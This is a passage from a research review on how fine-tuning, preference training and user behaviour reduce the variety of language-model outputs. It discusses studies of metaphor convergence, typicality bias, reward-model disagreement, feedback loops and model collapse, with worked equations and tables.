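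Preference training then removed most of the variety Instruct had regained. It had little effect on Think, perhaps because Think's answers were already so similar. The two assistants ended up with almost equal variety, so the broader data only delayed the loss.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety, but they improved much less than Instruct and Think. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they solved 50% to 61% at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. GPT-4.1 mini rated the RL-Zero models' stories better than the base model's about half the time, and those of Instruct and Think better 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models therefore kept their variety partly because training changed them little. The amount kept also depended on the type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions about format kept 99% on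 average, while those rewarded for working programs kept 88%.

In the one-word census in the previous section, models gave less conventional answers when users turned off their reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues turned off reasoning in the Think models by inserting an empty reasoning section before each answer. On most tasks, variety hardly changed. For stories, the mean distance rose from 0.20 to 0.25, still far below the base model's 0.54. They conclude that the narrowing comes from what the model has learned, not from reasoning before an answer.

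Their own figures for summaries of Reddit posts are an exception. The distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, but the summaries were also worse. The judge preferred them to a human-written summary 12.5% of the time, down from 38%.

### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer?

Few users would object if post-training reduced variety only by removing a base model's mistakes. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks whose answers a program can check, and measured the mean distance among all 16 answers to a problem and among only the correct ones.

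On GSM8K, the distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think. If training had only eliminated errors, the distance among correct answers would have stayed at 0.135, but it fell to 0.050. That drop of 0.085 is about 70% of the overall drop of 0.121, so most of the variety lost on this task was among correct answers.

The share due to narrowing among correct answers depends on the task. Karouzos and colleagues put it at 83% for instructions about format, 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and less than 10% for HumanEval, the programming tasks mentioned in the first section. These shares are rough. The averages in the paper's table give somewhat higher figures for maths and more than 60% for MBPP. The method also requires at least two correct answers to a problem, and the base model solves fewer problems than the assistants.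 The base model's correct answers therefore probably come from easier problems, which may have fewer possible correct answers.

Narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of voting, a common way to improve accuracy by asking a model the same question many times and taking the most frequent answer. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's score by 24 percentage points, but Think's by only 0.4. Think had less room to improve, since it was already right 93% of the time. But even among models of similar accuracy, those with more varied correct answers gained more from voting. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, apparently because the models' most frequent answer was often the misconception.

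Stories have no list of correct answers, so the method can't separate a loss of ideas from a drop in mistakes. The Vendi score, which estimates an effective number of different outputs, fell from 6.9 for the base model to 2.6 for both assistants. The judge also rated the assistants' stories much better than the base model's. Some of the missing variety must have been incoherent text, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

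### Is the narrowing already in the base model?

Fortier and colleagues argue that the base model has already learned to converge on certain answers and that fine-tuning only reveals this. They started with the 100 open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind* and two open model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, each in a smaller and a larger size. Mean cosine similarity rose from 0.79 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.83 at the end of training for the smaller Olmo 3 model, and from 0.71 to 0.81 for the smaller Tülu 3 model.

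They take these figures as evidence that most of the convergence happens before preference training. That seems right for Olmo 3 but is less convincing for Tülu 3, because 0.71 is about the similarity that Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers that express different ideas in response to the same query. Most of Tülu's similarity above that level appeared during preference training. In both families, however, almost the same queries had the most similar answers after fine-tuning and at the end of training, so the later stages added to an existing pattern.

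To find out what fine-tuning contributes, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B themselves. They used 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [comparison]", written by Claude. None of the 30 covered the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons that models usually make for them. The model therefore learned the format of a metaphor without seeing an answer it could copy.

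The model still used some comparisons much more often than others. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. On average, the most common comparison made up 39% of the 100 answers on a topic. Since the training examples contained none of these comparisons, the model must have learned them earlier.

The researchers then trained new copies of the model, adding one metaphor for each test topic. In one version, they added the comparison that was already the most common, such as time as a river. That single example raised the comparison's share of answers to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. In another version, they added the sixth most common comparison, which for time was a thief, and it appeared in only 1% to 12% of answers. In a third, they added implausible comparisons with food, such as time as a sandwich and doubt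 as sushi left out too long. The model did not take up any of these, and it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers after training on the sandwich comparison.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new habits, although existing tendencies make some habits much easier to teach. In Fortier and colleagues' repetition test, the model began to use the river metaphor after one copy in the training set and the sandwich metaphor after five to seven. Their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it is therefore too strong.

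Seven copies are also less than 1% of such a small training set. A habit that a teacher model repeats throughout millions of answers could easily be that common. The experiment shows that a single odd example has little effect, but not whether a whole dataset with a consistent style does.

### Prompting a base model like an assistant

The other part of the argument involves no training. Fortier and colleagues asked three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, to complete metaphors on the same five topics. As the first section described, Llama mostly compared time to a river when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help." The other two models also converged under this prompt, but they compared time to a thief, Olmo in 85% of its answers and Qwen in 76%.

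Other topics produced weaker favourites. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. For nostalgia, Llama's most common answer was a time machine, Olmo's a blanket and Qwen's a ghost, and none of these exceeded 31%. For hope, the favourites were a light, a candle and a lighthouse, which express nearly the same idea.

Prompts other than a friendly opening can also narrow a base model's answers. When the researchers gave Llama three well-known metaphors as examples (a rollercoaster, a drug and a storm), it compared time to a river in 82% of its answers. With less conventional examples (a library, a garden and a kettle), the river's share fell to 27%, and 71% of the answers used neither a river nor a thief. Those answers contained 26 different comparisons. The same base model can therefore give narrow or varied answers depending on the kind of text the prompt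 resembles.

Chat software supplies such a cue in every conversation by wrapping each message in a template with markers that show who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that these templates make answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high temperature.

### How both accounts can be right

Karouzos and colleagues measure how much variety is left after each stage of training, while Fortier and colleagues ask where the favourite answers come from. Both sets of results fit a simple account of what a base model learns.

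A base model learns from many kinds of text. Motivational writing may nearly always compare time to a river, while song lyrics or jokes may compare it to a rubber band or a worm. A plain prompt does not specify which kind of text comes next, so repeated completions draw on all of them. Fine-tuning teaches the model to continue every prompt as a helpful assistant's reply, so its answers become as narrow as the base model's already were in similar text. Measured variety therefore falls sharply during fine-tuning, as Karouzos and colleagues found, even though the river was already a common metaphor in the base model's completions. The 62% loss they measured might have been smaller if they had prompted the base model in the style of an assistant.

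Post-training can still change which answer a model favours. The base Olmo model mostly called time a thief when prompted like an assistant, but the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from its fine-tuned versions all call time a river. They acknowledge that such changes can happen between stages, and suggest that a base model may have several strong associations that different prompts or training data bring out.

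It is also unclear how the base model acquired these associations. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues found that an answer's frequency in the training text does not by itself predict whether models converge on it. Recent base models were also trained on a lot of text written by earlier chatbots. The researchers raise a similar possibility to explain why Qwen3 needs less prompting than the other models to converge. If this is right, some of the convergence in today's base models began in the post-training of older assistants.

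The studies differ most on what developers should do. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied fine-tuning data would solve the problem, whereas Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing on more teachers. The broader mixture did raise variety in Olmo 3, which supports Karouzos and colleagues' recommendation. But preference training then removed most of the gain, so more varied fine-tuning data would probably help only if developers also changed the later training stages.

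### Raters who prefer the familiar

Preference training can narrow a model even if fine-tuning leaves it varied. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the data used in post-training, attributes the narrowing to training objectives that concentrate probability on a small set of preferred answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of it to the people who supply the preferences. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters choosing between two equally good metaphors may pick the more conventional one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and derive its effect on the trained model.

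They assume that the reward $r$ for an answer $y$ has two parts, its true quality and its familiarity. For familiarity, they use the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The number $\alpha$ expresses how much raters favour familiar text. At zero, they judge on quality alone. Training then looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that give the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

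$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Developers include the penalty because a model that moves too far from the base model can score well with bad answers. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the base.

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires $r(y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ to have the same value for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

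$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where the symbol $\propto$ means that the probabilities still have to be scaled to sum to 1. Putting the two-part reward into this formula turns the familiarity term into another power of the base probability:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a base model compares time to a river with probability 0.5, to a thief with 0.3 and to a weaver with 0.2, and that all three metaphors are equally good. The quality term is then the same for each and cancels out. If raters have no typicality bias, the exponent is 1 and the probabilities stay as they were. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2:

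| | Base model | Squared | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Thief | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Weaver | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The effective number of ideas falls from 2.8 to 2.3, although nobody thinks the river is the best metaphor. An exponent of 2 has the same effect here as a temperature of 0.5. As the exponent grows, the river's share approaches 100%.

The formula also shows that narrowing can occur without typicality bias. Real answers are seldom exactly equal in quality, and the term $e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$ can turn a small difference in quality into a large difference in probability. If the thief scores 0.1 higher than the others and $\beta$ is 0.05, its odds against each of them rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. Preference training with a weak penalty will therefore concentrate the model's output on whichever answer is slightly better.

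### How strong is typicality bias?

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer, meaning the one to which a base model assigned higher probability, tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its typicality relative to the other answer went from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above.

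These numbers can't go straight into the exponent, though, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the estimate uses the average per token. For a 200-token answer, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 per unit of the average is about 0.003 per unit of the total. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is then 1.03 instead of 6.7. For a ten-token metaphor, it is about 1.6. These conversions assume that the bias is equally strong at every length, which nobody has shown. The estimate is good evidence that the bias exists, but the amount of narrowing remains uncertain.

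Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A rater might prefer the more typical one because it is clearer, which would not be a bias. In four other preference datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that five base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. But they could not match those answers on correctness, and GPT-4 provided the ratings in one of the datasets, so this check is weaker evidence about human taste.

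Typicality bias can't explain narrowing that occurs before preference training, when the Think models undergo almost all of their loss of variety. It better fits the later losses in Instruct and Tülu 3. In Instruct the bias may act indirectly, because some of the preference data came from a GPT model's judgments, and that model could have picked up the bias from its own training on human preferences. Zhang and colleagues use their analysis to motivate a prompting method, which is evaluated in a later section on increasing variety.

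### When people disagree about the best answer

Many developers train a reward model to predict how people will rate answers, then use its scores in place of human ratings during reinforcement learning. The model can reduce variety by scoring answers differently when people like them equally. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments to test how well automatic scores match people's ratings on open-ended queries.

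For each of 50 of their queries, they had 25 people rate each of 15 answers from 1 to 5 (18,750 ratings in total) and 25 people compare each of 10 pairs of answers (12,500 comparisons). Most preference datasets have only a few ratings for each answer, too few to distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that half the raters love and half dislike. People often disagreed here, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

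The researchers then compared the average human rating with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models whose scores were based on the probability they assigned to each answer. All three kinds of score matched human judgements less well when answers were similar in quality, and when people disagreed about them. This held for both single ratings and comparisons, and under several ways of choosing the answers.

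Some of this drop would occur even with a good reward model. When all the answers in a group have nearly the same average rating, small scoring errors can change their order. Answers that divide people tend to have similar averages, near the middle of the scale. The study therefore doesn't establish that reward models are especially bad at scoring contested answers.

The finding still matters for variety, because training uses reward scores even when they are unreliable. Suppose people like the river and the thief equally, but a reward model accidentally scores the river 0.1 higher. The formula above treats that 0.1 as a real difference in quality. The trained model then produces the river more often for every user, and raters who prefer the thief have no way to register that preference. Averaging the ratings has a similar drawback even without errors, because a single number can't represent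 two groups with opposite tastes.

### Fine-tuning can also raise variety

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that fine-tuning with enough examples moves a model's variety towards that of the examples, whether the model started with more variety or less. The pattern in the Olmo 3 results, that fine-tuning narrows a model unless it follows a stage that narrowed it more, is therefore not a general rule.

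They measure variety by the chance that two answers drawn independently for the same prompt are the same. For answers with probabilities $p_i$, this collision probability is

$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The collision probability is the reciprocal of a measure from the first section that gives extra weight to common ideas. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by that of the target, the population the model should imitate. A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than the target does, and a ratio below 1 means that it is too varied. In the metaphor example, the collision probability rises from 0.38 to 0.50 after preference training, a ratio of 1.3.

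Small training sets can push the ratio up even if they are unbiased. If many models are each fitted to a single toss of a fair coin, half will always predict heads and half will always predict tails. Their average prediction is fair, but each model gives the same answer every time. More tosses remove the problem. A small training set may also leave a model too varied if the model starts with its probability spread over many answers that the target never gives.

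Skobelev and colleagues tested this with four small assistants from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. They gave each model a respondent's demographic group and a question from one of three large opinion surveys, then compared the spread of its answers with that of real people in the group. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they gave roughly a third to two thirds as many effective answers as people did. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples of real answers, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

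One Qwen model began close to the human level, but a small number of examples raised its ratio to 2.2 on one of the surveys, and it recovered only with more data. A developer who fine-tunes on a few hundred examples could therefore make a varied model narrower, even when the examples come from a varied population.

The researchers repeated the experiment with programs that people had written for a public collection of coding problems. The two Gemma models produced less varied programs than people did, while the two Qwen models produced more varied ones. Fine-tuning on the human programs brought all four models closer to the human level of variety.

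These results fit the Olmo 3 findings. A model that learns from two teachers should give answers about as narrow as theirs, and training on a broader mixture should make its answers more varied again. The results also help explain why the sandwich metaphor took hold once it appeared often enough. If fine-tuning reproduces the variety of its data, much of the narrowing at that stage comes from the developer's choice of examples.

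This would be harder to apply to stories or advice than to surveys. A survey question has a handful of possible answers and thousands of respondents, so the data show how opinion is spread. A typical fine-tuning set has one answer to each prompt, often from another model. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly the model predicts the target's answers. But both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 anyway, and the bound rules nothing out once the divergence reaches 1, as it easily can for whole paragraphs.

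Fine-tuning trains a model to match its examples, so errors shrink as the examples accumulate. More data can't correct preference training this way, because its target is the sharpened distribution that Zhang and colleagues derived. If raters favour familiar answers, the model only learns that preference more accurately from more ratings.

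## Why does predicting what a user wants pull results towards the average?

When users leave something unsaid, an assistant's best guess at what they want is close to the average. This would narrow what people produce with the assistant even if its training had removed no variety.

### The best guess varies less than the truth

As an illustration rather than a description of any real assistant, suppose many people ask for a birthday poem and differ only in how sentimental they want it to be. Their preferred levels follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. A person who prefers level $\theta$ sends a message that conveys $s = \theta + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\tau^2$. This variance is small for a page of instructions and large for a request like "something for my mother's birthday".

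The assistant knows how tastes vary and how noisy the message is. It returns the poem with the smallest expected squared error, where the error is the gap between the level the person gets and the level they wanted. That poem sits at the average of all the preferences that fit the message, with likelier ones counting for more:

$$\hat\theta = k s, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

The message gets a weight of $k$ and the population average gets the rest. Since the messages have variance $\sigma^2+\tau^2$, the poems have variance

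$$k^2(\sigma^2+\tau^2) = k\sigma^2$$

The expected squared error is $(1-k)\sigma^2$, which is exactly the variance that the poems have lost.

| | Weight on the message ($k$) | Variance of the poems | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect message ($\tau^2 = 0$) | 1 | $\sigma^2$ | 0 |
| As much noise as taste ($\tau^2 = \sigma^2$) | 0.5 | $0.5\sigma^2$ | $0.5\sigma^2$ |
| No message | 0 | 0 | $\sigma^2$ |

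In the second case, someone who wants a poem two points more sentimental than average gets one that is, on average, only one point more sentimental. In the third, everyone gets the same poem. No other rule would have a lower average error in either case, so the assistant isn't malfunctioning.

The assistant could instead pick at random from the preferences that fit the message, choosing likelier ones more often. The poems would then vary as much as people's tastes do, but the expected error would double to $2(1-k)\sigma^2$, because the person's true preference and the randomly chosen one scatter around the best guess independently and by the same amount. With no message, each person in effect gets a poem that suits a random stranger. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), a paper on restoring damaged images, proves that the doubling does not depend on the bell curve.

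*A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (Freirich, Michaeli and Meir, 2021) shows that other ways of restoring variety often produce less error than random choice. In this example, the assistant can stretch its best guess away from the average by multiplying it by $1/\sqrt{k}$. When $\tau^2 = \sigma^2$, this restores the full variance with an error of $0.59\sigma^2$, compared with $0.5\sigma^2$ for the best guess and $\sigma^2$ for random choice. Stretching makes the results worse for people with ordinary tastes because it magnifies the noise in their messages. The error for someone with exactly average taste rises from $0.25\sigma^2$ to $0.5\sigma^2$, while the error for someone two standard deviations from the average falls from $1.25\sigma^2$ to $0.84\sigma^2$.

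Stretching works for sentimentality or length, but not for a choice between metaphors, such as a river or a thief. For that choice, the assistant satisfies the most people by always offering the most popular option. Suppose half of its users want a river, 30% want a thief and 20% want a weaver, but nobody says which. If the assistant gives everyone a river, 50% get what they wanted. If it picks metaphors at random in those proportions, the variety matches people's tastes, but only 38% get what they wanted ($0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2$). Variety and faithful expression are therefore different goals, though more information about each person helps with both.

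*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) tested this pull towards the average by having language models choose between Facebook pages on behalf of 1,000 users and comparing the choices with pages the users had actually liked. A generic agent chose less distinctive pages than the users had, by 0.21 standard deviations. The gap shrank to 0.08 for an agent that knew the user's gender, age and ten of their liked pages. Both effects are small, but they have the expected direction and relative size.

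### How much users choose to say

Real users decide how much to tell an assistant. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, build a model around that decision. Its assistant makes the best guess described above and knows exactly how tastes vary. Each user chooses how precise to make their message, which stands for everything they do to steer the result, including follow-up requests and edits. For someone whose taste lies at distance $d$ from the average, the total cost of using the assistant is

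$$\underbrace{k(1-k)\sigma^2 + (1-k)^2 d^2}_{\text{expected squared error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{2}\ln\frac{1}{1-k}}_{\text{effort}}$$

The first part of the error comes from noise in the message, and the second from the pull towards the average. The weight on effort, $\lambda$, is high when the user is in a hurry or the assistant is awkward to steer. Halving $1-k$ always takes the same additional effort, so conveying a taste perfectly would take infinite effort. Users can also do the task themselves, which carries a fixed penalty $\Gamma$ but gets them exactly what they want.

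The table shows what the formula implies for five people when $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\Gamma = 1.1$.

| Distance from average taste | Best choice | Average distance of the poem from the average | Expected squared error | Effort or cost of working alone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accept the default | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | Accept the default | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
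| 1 | Describe their taste roughly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | Describe it more precisely | 1.07 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| 2 | Work alone | 2 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

People with common tastes accept the default because it is already close to what they want. People with very unusual tastes would have to explain so much that writing the poem themselves is less work. The error is largest for people in between, such as the person at 0.85, for whom the default is just good enough to keep. Someone slightly more unusual describes their taste, which reduces their error. In this example, about 61% of people accept the default, 33% describe their taste and 6% write the poem themselves.

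Even people who describe their taste get a result that is, on average, closer to the population mean than they wanted. The poems therefore vary less than tastes do, with a variance of about 0.62 under the settings in the table, compared with 1 for the tastes. The variance would be about 0.53 if nobody could work alone. Increasing the effort needed to describe a taste does not always reduce variety further. When describing a taste takes too much effort to be worthwhile, everyone more than about one standard deviation from the average works alone, and the variance rises to about 0.78.

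If the assistant's default leans to one side of the average taste, everyone who accepts the default inherits the whole lean, and those who describe their own taste correct it only partly. Castro and colleagues show that a small lean hardly changes how well off users are on average, since about as many people gain from it as lose. A company that monitored only user satisfaction could therefore miss the lean.

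An assistant that underestimates how much tastes vary mainly harms people with unusual tastes, because it gives too little weight to their messages. When everyone uses the assistant, training it as though tastes varied somewhat more than they do can help, because people with unusual tastes then have less to explain. Stretching the best guess, as described above, helps them in a similar way.

### When the outputs train the next model

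In the repeated version of the model, the outputs of each round determine the assistant's assumptions about what people want in the next, while people's actual tastes stay the same. Castro and colleagues first assume that everyone uses the assistant.

After one round with the settings above, about 61% of the training data is exactly at the default. The next assistant therefore underestimates how much tastes vary, which makes it harder to steer. Suppose a message has a noise variance of 1. An assistant that estimates the variance of tastes at 1 gives this message a weight of 0.5. If its estimate is 0.25, the weight falls to 0.2. To get back to 0.5, the user has to reduce the noise variance to 0.25, which raises the effort from 0.35 to 0.80. Some users decide this isn't worth the effort, so the following round of training data is even narrower.

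In simulations, the variance of outputs declines over the rounds, whether tastes follow a bell curve, are spread evenly or form two groups. But people with unusual tastes say more about what they want, so their outputs form smaller clusters on either side of the default instead of all gathering there. These clusters then attract other people's outputs.

Whether variety disappears completely depends on the most unusual people. Castro and colleagues prove three results for symmetric populations with a continuous range of tastes:

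- If no taste lies beyond some maximum distance from the average, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. Even the most unusual person can gain only a limited amount by explaining themselves, and eventually the effort costs more.
- If there is no such limit but the variance is finite, outputs never become identical in a finite number of rounds, because someone is always unusual enough to explain. Variety can still shrink towards zero. The researchers believe that it does for a bell curve, but have not proved it.
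- If extreme tastes are so common that their variance is infinite, the variance of the outputs stays infinite too.

The first case seems closest to real life, since there are limits to how long or sentimental a poem can be. But the theorem doesn't establish how many rounds collapse would take. It also holds for any positive penalty for effort, however small, so collapse could be too slow to matter.

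Castro and colleagues consider three ways to stop the decline. One is to let people work alone, which keeps variance above a fixed minimum in every round. As the assistant becomes harder to steer, people with unusual tastes stop using it, and the work they do alone enters the training data. The next assistant suits them better, so they return and the decline starts again. But the minimum can be very low. By their formula, it is about 14% of the original variance when the model's penalty for working alone is 1.1, and only 0.02% when the penalty is 10. The guarantee depends on developers being able to collect the work people do alone, and on people with unusual tastes keeping the skill to do it.

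A second way is to reduce the effort it takes users to communicate what they want. If that effort falls fast enough, the variance of outputs returns to that of people's tastes. If it falls too slowly and tastes have a limit, the outputs can become identical first. The assistant then predicts that everyone wants the same thing, whatever their messages say, so reducing the effort further has no effect.

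The third way is to add human work to the training data, and the effect depends greatly on whose work developers add. In one simulation, replacing 1% of each round's data with work from the 1% of people with the most extreme tastes kept the outputs' variance at 0.57. Replacing 50% with work from the half of people closest to the average kept it at only 0.05. The extreme examples directly add only about 0.08 to the training data's variance. The rest of the benefit comes because the assistant gives unusual messages more weight, which makes it worthwhile for people to send them.

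### How this differs from model collapse

Models can also lose variety without any choice by users, when they train on other models' outputs. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse and attribute it to three sources of error: too few samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training methods. Rare content tends to disappear first. If 1% of metaphors compare time to a weaver and a model learns from a random 100 metaphors, there is a 37% chance that none of them makes that comparison. A model trained only on those 100 would not learn the comparison, and neither would later models trained only on its outputs.

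Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later versions predicted real text less well and produced more of the text that the original model considered likely, but also some strange text that it would never have written. The decline was minor when each version was also trained on a random 10% of the original data. Some of the narrowing may have occurred because the researchers generated text by searching for highly probable continuations instead of sampling.

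*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing all the old data at every step, which is a harsh assumption, with adding each new batch to everything that came before. The team trained language models with up to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out stories rose from one version to the next. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed the same or fell. Making the replacement dataset larger each time slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, so the benefit came from keeping the original data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written even the original stories, so the results show that accumulation preserves the starting data, but not whether it preserves human variety.

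Earlier researchers showed that, in a simple linear model, error grows without limit under replacement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extend that argument to prove that error stays bounded under accumulation. Generation $i$ adds error in proportion to $1/i^2$, and the sum of the $1/i^2$ terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

A bounded error doesn't guarantee that variety survives. In a test with images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline and preserved major differences such as gender, but the generated faces no longer seemed to vary in details such as glasses.

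Researchers still disagree about whether accumulation solves the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews arguments that accumulation only delays collapse and that each generation may need fresh real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a share of synthetic data as low as 0.1% can stop a model from improving further. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse, since a model that stops improving has not necessarily become worse. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, two groups looked at the same graph, in which error doubled and then levelled off, and only one called it collapse. *Position* concludes that developers can readily avoid the most catastrophic scenarios, but that the loss of rare content is a real threat.

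Developers also filter the text they train on, which can bring collapse back. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies a bell-curve model in which data accumulate. With 200 unfiltered samples per round, the model keeps about 99% of its original variance in the long run. If the developer keeps only the samples closest to a fixed ideal, the variance shrinks to zero even though the original data remain. The paper mainly concerns organisations such as hospitals, which can check synthetic data only against their own narrow records. A filter that favours familiar text would have a similar effect.

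In the decline that Castro and colleagues describe, the assistant learns the distribution of outputs perfectly, so none of these errors occur, and a larger dataset or a better training method would not help. Their loop does share the harsh assumption that new data replaces the old, because each assistant learns only from the latest outputs. Keeping the original data would stop the assistant's estimate of people's tastes from shrinking to a single point, which would remove much of the cause of the decline. But the outputs would still be narrower than people's tastes. This is true even in the first round, when the assistant knows those tastes exactly, because users leave things out.

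### Where the assumptions matter

The model's assistant always returns its single best guess, whereas chatbots usually sample. Castro and colleagues expect that sampling would reduce homogenisation without eliminating it. Their formulas suggest a stronger effect in the first round. If the assistant sampled from the preferences that fit each message, the outputs would vary at least as much as users' tastes do, even when users chose how much to say. But much of that variety would be random and wouldn't reflect what individual users wanted. Real chatbots also sample from probabilities that post-training has concentrated on a few answers.

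Another assumption is that perfect communication takes infinite effort. This is reasonable for a continuous quality such as tone, but a user who wants a thief instead of a river can say so in a word. In the supplement to their paper, Castro and colleagues analyse a population with only two possible tastes. Users can then state their taste exactly with finite effort, and if that effort is a small enough burden, everyone's best choice is to do so and no variety is lost. The pull towards the average should therefore be strongest for qualities that people find hard to put into words.

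The spiral also requires an assistant that gives less weight to explicit requests as its training data becomes less varied. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, so someone who asks for an unsentimental poem will probably get one even if few others want it, but this doesn't protect users who don't think to ask.

Users in the model know what they want, how the assistant will respond and how much effort each improvement would take. When the researchers instead let users see the result before deciding whether to keep it, variety still declined in simulations, with smaller swings as people left and returned. They did not model people who work out what they want to say as they write. Someone who would have discovered while drafting that they wanted a funny poem may accept a sentimental one without noticing any loss. The model's measure of error doesn't count this loss of deliberate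 expression because it compares the result with a preference the person already has.

Tastes may also change with use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that repeated choices do not prove a fixed preference, because earlier exposure may have shaped them. Likewise, it argues, a user's next prompt may reflect the assistant's previous replies. If people come to like the default, the output will be closer to what they want, so nobody will have a reason to opt out even as variety continues to shrink. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) adds that developers can keep synthetic text out of the training data but cannot undo AI's influence on the people who write the rest. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that changing tastes could compound the effect they describe. The next section covers experiments on whether suggestions change what people want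 to say.

The model has only one assistant. Several assistants with different defaults would preserve some variety, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that such differences are beneficial. Suppose half of all users had an assistant with a default one standard deviation above the average taste, and the other half had one with a default one standard deviation below it. If nobody sent a message, the outputs would have the same variance as people's tastes, but there would be only two different poems. The similarity between rival chatbots' answers suggests that real defaults are closer together than this.

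Finally, the model compares each result with what the user would have made alone. This suits a journalist writing an article, but not someone who can't write a poem and would otherwise have bought a card. In Kellogg Insight's *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI* (2023), Martin says that AI can let people do things they couldn't do before, which might add a little diversity. For those users, the right baseline is the shop's selection of cards, and even poems close to the assistant's default might be more varied than the cards.

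## What do text suggestions do to what people write?

In Castro and colleagues' model, people know what they want before the assistant guesses it, but people writing with text suggestions often don't, because suggestions tend to appear while they pause to decide what to say next.

Text suggestions could make people's wording more predictable, change what they write about, and lead them to deliberate less. Suppose someone reviewing a restaurant on their phone was going to call the soup "scalding", but taps "very hot" because the keyboard offers it. The new wording is more predictable but means almost the same thing. If the phone then offers "and the staff were friendly", they may write about the staff instead of the noise. They may also finish the review without asking themselves whether they enjoyed the evening. These effects can occur separately. For example, a review full of stock phrases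 can report a carefully considered opinion, and a writer can think hard about a suggested topic.

### How a suggestion enters the writing

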